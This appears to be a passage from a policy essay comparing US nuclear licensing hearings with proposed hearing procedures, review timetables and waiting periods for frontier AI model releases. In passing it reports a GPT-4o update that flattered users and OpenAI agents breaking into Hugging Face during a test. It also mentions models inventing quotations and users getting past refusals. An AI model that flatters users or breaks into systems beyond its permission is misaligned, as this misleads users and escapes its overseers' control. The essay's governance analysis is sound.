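A successful challenge to a rule can halt final licensing decisions across the nuclear industry, which no challenge to a single plant has ever done. In June 2012 a federal appeals court threw out the NRC's general finding that spent fuel could be kept safely at reactor sites until a permanent store was available. Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups had brought the case. Every new licence and renewal relied on that finding, so the agency stopped issuing final decisions on them for two years while it redid the analysis.

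But rules take time to write. The AEC issued its interim cooling criteria in June 1971 and the final ones 30 months later, about six times the gap between the Fable models. A rule that named a particular AI test or passing score could be out of date before it took effect. Rules about conduct, such as a requirement that developers disclose every failed safety test, should last longer. Once a rule exists, people also usually can't challenge it in an individual case. Someone who thought a model had passed a bad test would have to petition separately to change the rule.

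### Hearings during training

The NRC's 2026 rule lets boards hear a dispute while the staff are still reviewing the application. Gayed reports that the agency's general counsel said a hearing could begin "within a matter of weeks" after a board admits a contention. The NRC's March proposal explained two ways to keep a dispute from holding up a licence. A late contention would not count as pending until the board found good cause for its lateness, so nobody could delay a licence just by filing one. A board's decision would normally take effect at once, even if someone appealed.

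An AI regulator could start even earlier. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on the way the US government approves aircraft designs, would require a developer to get permission before training a large model. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. The developer would run the experiments when training ended.

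The proposal could accommodate public hearings, though it doesn't centre on them. Challengers could argue about the list of requirements while the model was training, when the developer could easily adapt to changes. A second, much shorter hearing could then consider whether the model had passed. For example, someone who thought the developer should test whether a patient user could get past the model's refusals would argue for that test at the first hearing, and could dispute only its result at the second.

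The NRC already has a hearing like the second one, on whether a reactor with a combined licence has passed its tests before it loads fuel. The challenger must make an initial case that the plant has failed or will fail one of these tests, and explain how that would make it unsafe. The NRC can let the plant start on an interim basis while the challenge is being decided. Even for this narrow hearing, the NRC must give notice at least 180 days before fuel loading. The procedure is also untried, because only Vogtle's two new reactors have reached that stage and neither had such a hearing.

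Narrowing the dispute can shorten the hearing but still leave a long wait before it. The Oyster Creek hearing on rust took two days, but it began more than a year after the petition. At Long Mott, the board took 164 days from the petition to decide which contentions to admit, or 121 days excluding the government shutdown. A short AI hearing would therefore need a very quick way to choose the issues.

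Challenges brought during training would also be limited, because developers can't reliably predict which abilities the finished model will have. The most important question may concern an ability that nobody expected.

### Models that change or never come out

Applicants at Sizewell B and Long Mott changed their plans while people were challenging them. AI developers can change their models much faster. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users so much that the company began to withdraw it three days later.

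A board could deal with this by judging a frozen copy, but it would also need to know which later changes mattered. Nuclear regulation has a workable rule, which lets a plant's owner make many changes without asking the NRC but requires permission for any that would make an accident more than minimally more likely or create the possibility of a new type of accident. The owner must record the changes it makes without permission so that inspectors can check its judgement. An AI developer could likewise fix a spelling error in its instructions to a model without permission, but would need permission to give the model access to the internet. Many changes would fall between these two, and a small amount of extra training can sometimes unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

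A hearing linked to public release would also miss what happens inside the company. A developer's staff can use a model for months before anyone outside sees it, including to help build the next one. *Certified Safe* lists unapproved use, including internal use, as the first of five major challenges for its scheme, and recommends regulating models from early development. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a hearing on whether to sell the model to the public might have come too late.

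### Restricting a model after its release

The least disruptive option for a developer is to release the model and let people petition for restrictions afterwards. The NRC has such a procedure in section 2.206 of its regulations. Anyone can ask the agency to change, suspend or revoke a licence without proving standing, and its staff consider the petition and give reasons for their answer.

Petitioners seldom get what they ask for. The NRC's inspector general found in 2017 that the agency had issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions filed from October 2012 to September 2016. Some of the petitions may still have helped, because owners sometimes fix a problem while the staff are looking into it. But the staff are usually judging a plant they have already approved, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* courts seldom review a refusal to act.

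In 1979, the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned under section 2.206 to close Indian Point. The petition was among the most successful of its kind, but the final answer took more than five and a half years.

Officials can act much faster when they want to. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic came three days after Fable 5's release and cited what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls "undefined national security concerns". Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, so it could comply almost at once. An AI version of section 2.206 would work better than the original if it set a deadline for an answer and let courts review refusals. But the regulator would still have to withdraw a model that customers were already using, which is harder than delaying its release.

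None of this works for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. No order can get every copy back, so a hearing has to come before release to be effective. Nuclear plants sometimes raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Shoreham's owner got permission to run the reactor at low power while the dispute over evacuation continued. Those tests made the reactor radioactive, so the plant, which never opened, became much more expensive to dismantle.

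Low-power licences also show how a staged release can help. In September 1981 the NRC gave Diablo Canyon a low-power licence. Within days the owner discovered that engineers had used the wrong unit's diagram to design some of the reactor's earthquake supports, and the NRC suspended the licence before the reactor had run. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers could similarly release it to selected partners while a board heard the remaining disputes. An open-weight developer could do this too, but only until it published the model.

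### Reading faster with AI

AI tools could shorten the part of a case in which challengers study the documents. The Citizens Association for Sound Energy received about 30,000 pages on Comanche Peak in 45 days. At two minutes a page, reading them would take one person 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. Within hours, an AI model could search the same pages for contradictions between a test report and the application. The shared document library for the Yucca Mountain case was an early attempt to speed up this work with ordinary search.

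Someone would still have to check the results, because models sometimes invent quotations or miss the importance of an odd phrase. Challengers also couldn't upload confidential files to a commercial AI service without violating a protective order, so they would need a model running on an approved computer. The best tools might come from the developer whose model they were contesting, or from one of its competitors.

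Reading was only part of the problem. Comanche Peak's pipe supports became a serious issue because Walsh and Doyle had worked on them and were willing to testify. Judges also need time to think about the testimony. Meanwhile, developers can use the same tools to release models faster. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from struggling with basic programming to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. If that pace continues, hearings could fall further behind even if they became twice as fast.

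### Making developers wait

The options above fit the hearing to the release schedule, but Congress could instead require the developer to wait for the hearing. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He proposed this as a limit on internal use and did not propose a hearing, but a hearing during that wait would cover the period before public release, which a hearing on the release itself would miss.

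Ninety days is about three-fifths of the NRC's shortest track, so the procedure would have to be very compressed. One possible timetable is:

| Days | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–25 | A public advocate and outside experts read the safety case and test the model |
| 26–30 | They submit their contentions |
| 31–40 | The developer answers, and the board admits up to three |
| 41–65 | The developer discloses relevant papers, and both sides submit written evidence |
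| 66–70 | The board questions the witnesses |
| 71–90 | The board writes its decision |

Hearings could keep pace with AI releases only if the advocate already had money, security clearance and enough computing power on the first day. Volunteers who still had to find a lawyer and an expert would miss the deadline for contentions. The board would also have to write its decision quickly. Parker needed 83 days to write his report on Windscale, though he had 100 days of evidence to cover.

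The law would also have to say what happens if the board isn't finished on day 90. *Certified Safe* describes how the 1938 American drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, after which the company could start selling it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an agency reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962. Kelsey's power to ask for more evidence mattered more than the length of the deadline, and an AI board with a short deadline would need a similar power.

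Delaying a model that is good at finding software flaws keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. A delay may also leave people using an older model that is less safe. These drawbacks are the best argument for exempting minor updates and concentrating on models with substantially new abilities. They are a weaker argument against having any waiting period, because a developer that knew about the 90 days in advance could plan for them, as nuclear companies plan for a licence review.

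The harder objection is that rivals might not wait. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (June 2026) quotes a critic named Giansiracusa, who called a slowdown "literally impossible" and said Elon Musk would never agree to one. In September, Musk did back Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Axios, though supporting a slowdown is much easier than holding back a finished model.

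A law could make every company that sells AI models in the United States wait, including foreign ones, but it could not stop a foreign developer from using a new model at home or publishing its weights. At Anthropic's recent pace of releases, a company that waited 90 days would fall a little over half a release behind a foreign rival that didn't wait, and one that waited for the NRC's standard track would fall almost two releases behind.
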